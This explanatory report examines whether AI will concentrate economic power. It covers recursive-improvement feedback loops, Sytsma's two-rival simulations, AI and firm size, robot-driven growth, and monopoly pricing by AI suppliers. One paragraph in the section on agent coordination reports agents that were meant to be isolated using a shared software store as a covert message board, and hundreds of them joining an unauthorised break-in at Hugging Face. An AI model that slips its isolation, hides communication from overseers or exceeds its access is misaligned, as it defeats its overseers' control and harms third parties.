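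Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, which would make the true figure even lower. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

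The average may hide much of that strengthening. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR's later estimate for Anthropic also suggests strengthening, although a doubling of the pace does not by itself meet the condition, because progress could double in speed once and then stay at the new speed.

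Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half, and almost all further savings must come from the other. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at best double its speed on them.

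Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then be far enough ahead to hold a monopoly in software, yet have no great advantage in medicine, where hospitals hold the data it would need.

In another loop, a more capable model brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data to make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly happening already inside single firms. But followers have revenue too, and AI companies still get most of their budgets from investors, who can fund a company that is behind. The revenue loop favours the leader only if the leader's budget grows faster than its rivals' budgets.

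None of these calculations includes a rival. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power between firms, but their equations describe either one AI developer or the world as a whole. Some models of the AI race do have two players, but they assume that the winner takes almost everything. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) sets the payoff for coming second at about zero and shows that rivals will then deploy AGI early even when they expect a net loss from doing so. That may describe how companies behave if they believe the winner takes everything, but it can't show that the belief is correct, because the model assumes it.

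### A model with two rivals

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) works out whether a lead grows or shrinks instead of assuming the answer. The rivals are two countries or blocs, not companies, which matters a good deal when applying the results to monopoly.

Sytsma follows three gaps between leader and follower. X is the gap in the quality of their technology, Z the gap in how widely they deploy AI across the economy, and H the gap in hardware. Each is a difference in natural logarithms, so 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 1 means 2.7 times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

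dX/dt = φ + λx X + β min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = ξ + ρX + λz Z − τ max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λh H

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: below 0 the follower catches up, above 0 the lead feeds itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
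| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the technology improves through use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The min in the first equation means that a country learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The max in the second applies the brake τ only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. Y is the gap in income. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, so that income depends on capital, technology and deployment:

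Y = αK + (1 − α)(X + Z).

Here K is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and α = 0.3 is capital's share of income. If investment responds quickly, capital keeps pace with productivity and Y is X + Z. If it responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to appear. When hardware limits deployment, H replaces Z in both versions.

After the head start fades, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If hardware is also plentiful, only X and Z affect each other, and the lead dies away if two conditions hold:

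λx + λz < 0 and λxλz − βρ > 0.

The first condition means that the two gaps, taken together, naturally tend to close. The second means that they close faster than the feedback loop between technology and deployment can reopen them. If either condition fails, even a tiny lead grows.

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, one of several, AI progress stalls and followers catch up. Sytsma sets both λx and λz to −0.25, β to 0.05 and ρ to 0.1. λx + λz is then −0.5, and the second test gives 0.0625 − 0.005 = 0.0575, so the gap closes. Even its slowest-closing part halves in about four years.

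In the "development flywheel", AI does not improve itself, and λx and λz are both −0.2. On its own, each gap would halve in three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so use improves the technology a great deal and better technology spreads quickly. The second test gives 0.04 − 0.81 = −0.77, so the lead grows, and it grows fast while hardware is plentiful. A 10% lead in both technology and deployment would become a more than twentyfold lead in five years.

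Hardware would probably run short first. The tests then become λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx(λh + μ) − βμ > 0, provided τ is large enough to hold back deployment. The flywheel has λh = −0.2 and μ = 0.1, so it fails the second test, with 0.02 − 0.09 = −0.07. The lead still grows because the leader spends its extra income on more hardware, but the gap in logarithms now takes about four and a half years to double instead of one year.

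The "intelligence explosion" case models recursive self-improvement. λx is 0.1, so the technology gap widens even if nobody deploys anything. λz is −0.1, and β and ρ are both 0.1. λx + λz is therefore zero, which fails the first test, and λxλz − βρ is −0.01 − 0.01 = −0.02, which fails the second. The lead grows even though the loop through deployment is weak.

In a fourth case, the "stable gap", the leader stays ahead for all twenty years of the simulation, but its lead does not keep growing because scarce hardware holds it back. With plentiful hardware, the same values would give 0.0225 − 0.08, which is below zero, and the gap would widen. More chips for everyone would therefore favour the leader, because it can use them better.

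### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead, and separately counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within twenty years.

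| Head start and investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The leader reached the 100-fold mark in about half of all runs, and the gap was closing in only about a fifth. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of gaps that closed, because the head start does not appear in the equations' stability tests.

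In the runs in the middle column, the leader's income was on average only about 30% above the follower's after twenty years, a gap that a country or a company could tolerate.

About half the runs reached 100-fold, but that share depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the parameters. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight started with self-improving AI. These produced 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold. Roughly 78% of the runs with self-improvement got that far, against about 5% of those without it. The simulations therefore don't measure how likely dominance is. They do show that, within this model, dominance depends almost entirely on whether a technological lead reinforces itself.

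The ranges for β and ρ also favour the leader. Sytsma says that these have no empirical precedent, and lets both run from 0 to 1. The product of their midpoints is 0.25, while the product of the fastest catch-up rates in the table is only 0.108. Midpoint values therefore fail the second test even at the fastest catch-up rates, at least while hardware is plentiful. Hardware shortages are the main reason so few of the runs without self-improvement ended in extreme dominance. Of the 82 that did, 80 did so because the leader reinvested in hardware, and only two because of the flywheel alone.

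The upper limit for λx is rough too. Software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that only the leader automates its research and that this quadruples its pace, adding 4.2 a year. Half of that counts towards general quality, and a quarter of that half survives imitation, which leaves about 0.5. But 0.5 is the rate at which the leader pulls away, whereas λx is a rate per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader is already 2.7 times ahead. The simulated lead grows more slowly than the calculation implies when it is smaller than that, and faster when it is larger. Sytsma also notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, a runaway lead would level off at some very large size.

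Even with self-improvement, the leader took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold mark. Sytsma tested what a follower could do in the meantime by starting one of two policies once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

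| Policy | Extreme dominance avoided, with self-improvement | Extreme dominance avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helps against self-improvement. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of those cases if it began while the gap was small. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, but the results support this only in part. Without self-improvement, going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate, and strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. These last results come from only about 80 runs.

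### From countries to companies

Workers change employers much more often than they change countries. An engineer who leaves the leading AI company takes a good deal of know-how along, which helps the follower catch up and so lowers λx. In the intelligence explosion above, any λx below −0.1 would close the gap while hardware was plentiful, and departures and imitation might plausibly lower it that far. They would not stop the flywheel, because that would require a λx of about −4, at which the technology gap would halve every two months by itself.

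However, a flywheel as strong as Sytsma's seems unlikely among AI companies at present, because it requires a large β and user data seems to matter little. Records of AI agents' work could change that.

A company that is behind can also buy the same chips as the leader. In Sytsma's model, hardware spending depends on income. This is realistic for countries, since a poorer one has less to invest, but a company with modest sales can raise billions if investors believe in it. The leader may still get the best terms, or reserve so much of a chipmaker's output that little remains for anyone else. But a court can strike down an exclusive contract or block a merger between rival developers, a power no court has over two rival blocs.

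Other differences between companies and countries make a company's lead harder to overcome. Each country can deploy AI in its own economy, but companies compete for the same customers, so one firm's gain is often another's loss. Investors who see a company falling behind can withdraw within months. A country with a tenth of its rival's income continues to exist, but a company in that position may go bankrupt or sell itself to the leader.

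The 100-fold threshold also means less for companies, since plenty of small firms survive beside competitors a hundred times their size. A small AI company with a good model could still limit how much the leader can charge. Sytsma's growth model can't show whether this would happen, because it assumes competitive markets and leaves out market power.

The model is best used to decide what to measure. If AI speeds up AI research, we need to know how quickly the leader's knowledge spreads, who else can get chips, and whether rivals can use the same AI in their own research.

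### Using the leader's model to overtake it

Sytsma's highest values for λx assume that only the leader has automated its research. But an AI company usually sells access to its models. Suppose its sixth model helps to build the seventh, and the seventh helps to build the eighth. Once the eighth is on sale, a rival can buy access and use it to help build its own ninth-generation model, without having paid to develop the sixth or seventh. The AI doing the rival's research is then as good as the leader's.

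Access to the model wouldn't let the rival catch up completely. The rival would still lack the leader's chips and training code, and would have to rediscover some of what went into the seventh and eighth models. But it could do research at roughly the leader's speed, and a lead that depended on better AI researchers would stop growing.

A company could respond by keeping its best model in-house, as OpenBrain does. In June 2027 OpenBrain's internal AI makes algorithmic research ten times faster, while Agent-1, the model it sells, could at best double the pace. In July OpenBrain releases a better model, but it is a cheaper and less capable version of the internal one. A company could also sell its best model but ration access, since automated research takes enormous numbers of copies. Or it could bar customers by contract from using the model to build a competitor.

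Withholding a model costs a company less money when its lead is larger. A company one month ahead that delayed its release by six months would lose customers to rivals. A company nine months ahead could wait six months and still be three months ahead when it released the model. By then, its rivals would be doing their research with the leader's six-month-old model or with their own. The shortcut of using the leader's model therefore works well when the race is close, but fails when a follower is far behind and needs it most.

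A rival could also steal the leader's model. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, which OpenBrain never released, but the stolen model does not make up for China's lack of chips. In August 2027, China's leading AI company is only two months behind, but it has far less computing power and a research multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25.

### Investors, chipmakers and customers

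Demands from the investors, suppliers and customers the leader depends on could also hold it back. When OpenAI set out to build more of its own computing capacity through the Stargate project, it became less dependent on Microsoft but took on SoftBank as a major investor and Oracle as a supplier.

Serving customers also uses chips that research needs. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 25% for experiments. A company that had to serve more paying users to satisfy its investors would have less computing power for both, and would improve its models more slowly. If followers were close enough to force prices down, it would need even more paying users to raise the same amount of money.

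This is a convincing argument that the leader would slow down, but a weaker one against monopoly, because the leader's backers want different things. Investors may insist on revenue, but they have no reason to prevent a monopoly that would make them very rich. Chipmakers do have a reason, since a single buyer could dictate prices to them. Large customers would also gain from keeping a second supplier in business, although each might prefer to let the others pay for it.

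Companies that need outside money also find it harder to withhold models. A company that must show sales every quarter has to sell something close to its best model, which rivals can then use. Once its profits cover its research and it has enough chips of its own, it can withhold its best model and refuse its investors' demands. Google is closer to that position than most because its large advertising business can pay for its chips and data centres, though it still answers to shareholders and relies on outside manufacturers.

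## Theory of the firm: does cheap AI labour favour small firms or giant ones?

Among the firms that buy AI, the hope is that people without money or training will be able to start businesses and rise. The argument goes like this:

1. A new firm needs skilled work, such as programming, accounting and legal advice, before it has customers to pay for it.
2. Employees expect their salaries whether or not anything sells, so only people with savings or investors can start a firm that needs much of this work.
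3. AI that can do the work rents by the hour. The founder pays only for what the firm uses, and can stop at once if nobody buys.
4. The founder no longer needs to have the skills, or to know enough to hire people who do.
5. Lack of money and lack of training therefore stop keeping people out of business.

Cheap AI labour could let more people start firms. Someone who wants to sell scheduling software to dentists might spend $400,000 in the first year on two programmers, a designer and some hours of a lawyer's time. If AI could do the same work for $4,000, many people could pay for it out of savings. *AI and the Economy* calls such AI "synthetic labor", which works without tiring and which a firm can copy almost instantly. AI could also make up for a founder's inexperience. Someone leasing a first shop faces a landlord who has signed hundreds of leases, and an AI agent could bargain for the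 newcomer by drawing on millions of earlier deals.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a founder who knows no law may not notice a bad contract. But even if every step holds and small firms start, established ones can use the same AI to grow. To say which effect is larger, we need to know what limits the size of a firm.

### Why firms have the size they do

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well. He answered that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and check the result. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm can avoid much of them by hiring an employee and giving instructions, but managing people is costly too. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises Coase's rule as placing the boundary of the firm where organising one more activity inside costs as much as buying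 it on the market.

AI could lower both the cost of dealing with outsiders and the cost of supervising employees. Suppose a furniture maker needs an hour of design work, which costs $50 whether an employee or an outsider does it. Finding and checking an outsider adds $20, while supervising an employee adds $15, so the firm employs its own designer. If AI cuts the cost of dealing with outsiders to $2 but not the cost of supervision, the firm will buy its designs from an outsider. If AI also cuts the cost of supervision to $1, the firm will keep its own designer.

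*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) focuses on market transactions. AI agents might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, so the paper expects large changes in what firms make for themselves and what they buy. It does not predict that small firms will win. Others understandably draw that conclusion, since a one-person company that can find, hire and check twenty suppliers in an afternoon can assemble much of what a large firm's departments provide.

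Easier transactions also create problems, though, and several are worse for newcomers. Shahidi and colleagues note that when AI makes job applications almost effortless to write, employers receive too many and struggle to pick the right person. Similarly, a supplier that receives ten thousand automated enquiries might answer only the customers it already knows.

AI agents are also difficult to trust because anyone can start or shut one down at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) warns that an agent's promises may be only "cheap talk". A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that AI agents have no such system yet. Until they do, people can trust an agent's promise only about as much as they trust the firm behind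 it, which favours well-known firms.

Platforms may also decide whose agents can trade. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A shopping site could block users' own agents and lend them ones that steer them towards its own products. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues more generally that, depending on the institutions around it, the same technology can spread its gains widely or produce "concentrated protocol rent", which goes to whoever controls the rules for dealings between agents.

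### Why AI might remove the limit on size

Hadfield and Koh start from the opposite puzzle, which the economist Frank Knight raised in 1933. Every firm has a reason to keep expanding, because it might end up with a monopoly, so something must limit its growth. Economists have suggested that managers run out of attention, information gets lost as it passes from person to person, and employees shirk when nobody is watching.

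Hadfield and Koh doubt that these human weaknesses apply to AI. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to build them without any wish to shirk. A firm can also copy what one agent learns to all its other agents, so its costs may fall as it grows. If agents trained in one industry are also good at another, the firm can expand there too. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones, each active in many industries, once it becomes cheap enough to keep very different abilities in one organisation.

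Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm does not necessarily have market power. A company with 5% of each of two hundred markets would be enormous but could still lose its customers to rivals in all of them.

### Competence and coordination

In 2025, answers to this question were mostly informed speculation. Imas, Koh and Legg, all at Google DeepMind, have since built a mathematical model of it in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). Their main idea is to separate two abilities that people tend to lump together. Competence is how good a worker is at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well a worker works with others, and it determines how productivity changes as the firm grows.

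In their worked example, a firm has m workers, each of whom may be a person or a copy of an AI. Let L be the firm's competence and k the average coordination of its workers. Output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^k × 1/(1 + m).

The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The third is the benefit of building on what colleagues have done. The last is the cost of spreading attention over more colleagues. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives the size at which output per worker is highest:

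m* = 1.75/(1 − k) − 1.

L does not appear in this formula. A more competent AI raises output by the same proportion in firms of every size, so it gives firms no reason to grow. Better coordination does:

| Coordination (k) | Best size (workers) | Output per worker in a firm of six, compared with a firm of the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 94% |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 86% |
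| 0.99 | 174 | 81% |
| Above 1 | no limit | falls towards zero as the largest firm grows |

The last column, which follows from the same formula, is fairly good news for small firms. Even when the best size is 174, a firm of six produces only about a fifth less per worker than a firm of that size, and it might make up the difference by offering something different. The sizes also include AI copies, so one founder running 56 copies counts as a firm of 57.

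When coordination is above 1, there is no best firm size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive. How much this hurts small firms depends on how far above 1 it is. At 1.01, a firm with a million AI copies produces about 7% more per copy than a firm with a thousand. At 1.05, it produces about 41% more. Even a 7% gap could decide which firms survive if they sell identical products, but it may not matter to many customers if the products differ.

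Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc", and nobody has measured the 1.75, so the exact sizes are illustrations. The threshold at 1 does not depend on those sizes, and their general model has the same threshold under much looser assumptions.

### Four kinds of AI

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores on the two tasks, which gives more weight to the lower average. A firm of six coders has a competence of 1.8, while a firm of three coders and three writers has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It means an AI can be better than the average person and still be less competent than a well-chosen team.

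The firms sell in two markets. In the large one, buyers will take any amount at a fixed price. In the niche one, the price falls as sales rise and reaches zero at 200 units. Running one AI copy costs 1, and people will work for anything above 0.25. Imas and colleagues then introduce four kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | Best size of an AI-only firm | Large market | Niche market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI: matches the average person in competence and coordination | about 7 copies | AI firms, and all 14 people | AI firms |
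| Supercompetent: beats everyone at both tasks, but coordinates no better | about 7 copies | Human coordinators working with AI | Teams of human coders and writers |
| Supercooperative: coordination above 1, without beating the best person at every task | no limit | One giant AI firm | Human firms, and firms that mix people and AI |
| Superintelligent: beats everyone at both tasks, with coordination above 1 | no limit | One giant AI firm | Coders and writers, alongside AI firms |

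A giant firm therefore emerges only where AI coordinates very well and the market is big enough to use that advantage. Strictly, Imas and colleagues prove that one firm takes over only as the market grows without bound. A niche such as repairing church organs has too few customers to make a million AI copies worthwhile, so small firms can survive there.

In the example, minimal AGI puts nobody out of work, but it cuts the pay of coders and writers from 4.15 to 2.90. With supercompetent AI, they earn 0.39, and the coordinators, whose skill is now scarcer, earn 0.48.

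Human-only firms also depend on people accepting low pay. In the example, a person will work for a quarter of what an AI copy costs to run. Imas and colleagues also tried a version in which people want at least as much as a copy costs and AI scores 4 at both tasks. In that version, human-only firms disappear when AI coordination reaches about 0.85, long before any giant firm appears. As computing gets cheaper, people would have to accept less and less pay for human-only firms to survive on these terms. Imas and colleagues examined superintelligence only near the threshold, so they do not claim that these firms would last if AI kept improving.

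### How well AI agents work together today

Current AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments that Ord published in 2026, in which the output of a group of agents grew roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team therefore raised output by 39% to 60%. That power is k in the worked example, so these figures would imply a best size of only two to five agents. The figures probably understate the value of teams, as Imas and colleagues acknowledge, because a team also finishes sooner.

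Other tests support this. Cemri and colleagues found in 2025 that multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because agents lost information when handing over work or did not check it properly. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. These tests used models that are now old, but in September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. He mostly credited single agents that can work for a long time.

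One piece of their evidence is ambiguous. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a coordination failure because the agents were not doing their assigned work and shared false beliefs about how it would be graded. But hundreds of agents organised themselves without instructions, so the obstacle may be getting large groups of agents to pursue the firm's goals, rather than getting them to cooperate at all.

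In the model, small firms that do more with fewer people have the advantage if AI keeps getting more competent while its coordination lags. Imas and colleagues see early signs of this in lean startups. But small firms would lose this advantage if coordination caught up. Imas and colleagues warn that an economy close to the threshold could reorganise after an improvement too small to show up on any benchmark.

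### A giant that only breaks even

Imas and colleagues assume that every firm breaks even, so the giant firm in their model is not yet a monopolist in the usual sense. If it tried to charge more than its costs, an outsider could replace the entire industry by offering customers a better deal. This threat makes the giant pass on all its savings, and its customers are better off than if they bought from many small firms.

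In practice such a challenge would be hard to mount. Because unit costs fall with size, the challenger would have to be gigantic from its first day, with enough chips and enough customers willing to switch at once. If nobody can do that, the giant faces only small competitors. With coordination at 1.05, a competitor a thousand times smaller has unit costs about 41% higher. The giant would then have considerable, though far from unlimited, market power, because it could charge up to 41% above its own costs before that competitor could undercut it.

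This giant uses AI that everyone else can rent at the same price. If the giant owned the only good model, it could keep rivals out more easily. Imas and colleagues say that a "firm singularity" is unlikely in practice because of regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts.

### Machines that build machines

So far the labour has been mostly desk work, but a founder who wants to make furniture also needs machines. Machines are expensive largely because people make them, out of parts that other people made. Suppose that building a certain machine takes $10,000 of materials, energy and land, plus $60,000 of labour, and wears out 30% of another machine like it. The machine then costs $100,000. If robots do the labour, there are no wages, but robots wear out too, so suppose that building the machine now uses up 40% of another one. Its cost is then $10,000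 plus 40% of itself, or about $16,700. All of that ultimately pays for materials, energy and land, apart from the interest on money tied up in the meantime.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated how fast an economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced its workers. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on each industry's equipment. He found that output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. At one doubling a year, an industry that makes 1,000 robots a year would make about a million a year after a decade.

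This assumes AGI but no other new technology. The price of robots has little effect on the result. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which gives a fuller version of the calculation, finds that output still doubles in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories keep today's hours. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two or three times as much equipment per tonne as the best deposits ran out, but growth would hardly slow because mining is such a small part of the economy. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, does not treat scarce raw materials as a hard barrier either.

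Some readers of the calculation thought chips would be the bottleneck, since chip factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that they are too small a share of the equipment to matter much, but admitted that he had not studied them in detail and that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. One company makes all the most advanced lithography machines, so pointing to a small share of spending is not enough to answer the objection.

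For a founder without capital, the price of a robot matters more than the growth rate. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working round the clock. Over three years of continuous work, it would cost $1.14 an hour, before electricity, computing and repairs. Small manufacturers could rent robots at about that price and compete without employing workers.

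But they could not do so at first, because while robots are scarce, an owner has no reason to rent one out for a dollar or two when the customer would otherwise pay a worker $30. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise before they fall, as investors bid against everyone else for machinery and builders. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is still small compared with the world's billions of workers. During that period, people who already own machines would do very well, and a furniture maker with no capital would pay more for a saw.

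Robots also don't remove every advantage of size. A furnace that is twice as long, wide and tall holds eight times as much metal but loses heat through only four times the surface. A small steelmaker with free labour would therefore still have higher costs than a large one.

The robots of 2026 are a long way from reproducing themselves. Binder reports that they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder argues that the bodies are already good enough and that only the control is missing. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over fifty years, and surgeons operate through remote-controlled machines. This is a reasonable argument that a clever enough AI could do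 skilled physical work, but it does not show that robots can make the motors, gearboxes and chips that go into other robots, and none of Binder's current examples comes close to that. A user who reposted Moorhouse's interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

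### When everyone can enter

If the hopeful argument is right and anyone can start a firm with rented experts and, eventually, rented robots, a great many people will, and competition will take away most of what they hoped to earn. In the entry model from the cost calculations, a market of size 100 would have 99 firms if entry cost only 0.01, and each would earn 0.01 before paying that cost.

Cheap AI labour also makes skills less of an advantage. In Imas and colleagues' example economy, when six coders are the only workers, each earns about six times what they would accept, because nobody can make more coders. AI ends that scarcity because it can be copied. Expert labour gives a founder an advantage only while other people can't get it, and the argument here is that AI makes it available to everyone.

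The money then goes to the owners of whatever remains scarce. If robots make bread for almost nothing, a bakery on a busy corner can still earn more than one in a back street, but the landlord can raise the rent until the difference is gone. The owner of a data centre or factory with a grid connection also holds something scarce, as does a pharmacy with one of a limited number of licences. The AI supplier may also take a share, depending on how much competition it faces.

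Customers' trust is scarce too. Somebody choosing between ten thousand new tax advisers, all using the same AI, has little besides a familiar name to judge them by. And if most customers come through one app store or search engine, its owner can charge for access to them. Incumbents tend to have both trust and distribution, so they may keep their customers even if they lose their advantage in labour.

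AI could weaken this advantage as well. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a buyer's agent can read every review, compare thousands of sellers and ignore advertising. It may therefore find a good unknown firm that a person would have missed. They also caution against expecting perfect competition. Prices for the same product largely didn't converge on the internet, though many economists had expected them to. When products differ, easier searching can even raise prices, because buyers find the product that suits them best and are less willing to give it up. Firms, including small ones, can therefore still profit from unusual products.

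People can also make a living from a firm that earns no profit in the economist's sense, because its costs include a normal wage for the founder. A self-employed consultant who takes home what an employer would have paid is breaking even in this sense. For someone who could not previously get that job, this is upward mobility. The gain lasts only as long as the founder's work is worth paying for, and AGI would put that in doubt. The founder would still benefit as a customer from the low prices that competition brings, but would need to own something scarce to get ahead of others.

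Another way to profit is to sell the firm before the imitators arrive. Shlomo sold Base44 to Wix, which already had the customers.

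## Models of dependence: can an AI supplier squeeze the small firms that buy from it?

Suppose AI labour costs $1 an hour to run and does the work of a person who earns $30 an hour. A founder who needs 2,000 hours of it would pay $2,000 at cost. If only one company sells it, that company can charge $29.90 an hour, or $59,800 in total, which is only $200 less than an employee's wages. The supplier keeps $28.90 of the $29 that the technology saves on each hour. If a second company sells the same thing, the two undercut each other until the price is close to $1, and the buyers keep the saving, at least until competition among them forces them to lower their own prices.

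At $29.90 an hour, AI does little to help a person without savings start a business. The founder could still stop renting the AI at any time, but the first year of the dental scheduling business would cost nearly $400,000 instead of $4,000.

A supplier that charges everyone the same price also loses some sales. Suppose AI costs $1 an hour to run, and customers would pay $30 an hour for 100 hours of work that people do now and $5 an hour for another 400 hours that nobody would hire a person for, such as answering a small shop's emails at night. At $30 the supplier earns $2,900 after running costs. At $5 it sells all 500 hours but earns only $2,000, so it charges $30 and the shop doesn't buy. If it could set a separate price for each customer, it would sell all 500 hours and earn $4,500. The shop would get the service, but would pay the full $5 an hour that it was worth to the shop.

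AI suppliers are in a good position to charge each customer a different price because they can see how much each one uses and often what for. They would have to stop customers who pay $5 from reselling to those who pay $30. Per-customer pricing could bring more small firms into business while leaving them very little profit, and a founder whose product sold well might have to pay more for AI.

### Wages, taxes and access fees

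The example holds the worker's wage at $30, but wages would change if AI took over much of the work. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, use a general-equilibrium model, which solves for prices and wages across the whole economy together. Some workers in the model, such as translators and routine coders, compete directly with AI, so their wage equals the price of AI as long as firms use both. Others, such as software architects, help to build AI and are also useful elsewhere.

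A monopolist produces less AI than competing suppliers would, which keeps the price up. It also hires fewer of the people who build AI, which keeps their pay down. The table gives the model's results for the values in Jackson and Kanik's simulations, when AI is four times as productive as the minimum needed for anyone to use it. The two kinds of worker are equal in number, and total output before AI is 1.

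| | Before AI | Competing AI suppliers | One AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of replaceable workers (and price of AI) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Wages of workers who build AI | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| AI supplier's profit | none | 0 | 0.12 |
| Total output | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

The monopolist's price is about 39% above the competitive one but 31% below the old wage. Buyers therefore gain even from a monopolist, and by more than the $30 example suggests, though replaceable workers bear much of the cost.

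A tax on the monopolist's profit could not fully compensate those workers at this stage, since they have lost 0.15 and the profit is only 0.12. The shortfall is proportionally larger just after adoption begins, when the monopolist sells little AI at a small margin but wages are already falling. In the simulation, profit equals the workers' losses once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the start of adoption. Until then, a government that wanted to compensate them fully would also have to tax the people who build AI.

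Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would restore the competitive outcome. Jackson and Kanik say that taxing all the profit would also work, but this depends on their assumption that a company that keeps no profit would choose to produce the competitive amount. Workers as a whole do better under competition. If the builders of AI compensated the replaceable workers for their losses, the builders would have 0.75 left under competition and 0.57 under an untaxed monopoly.

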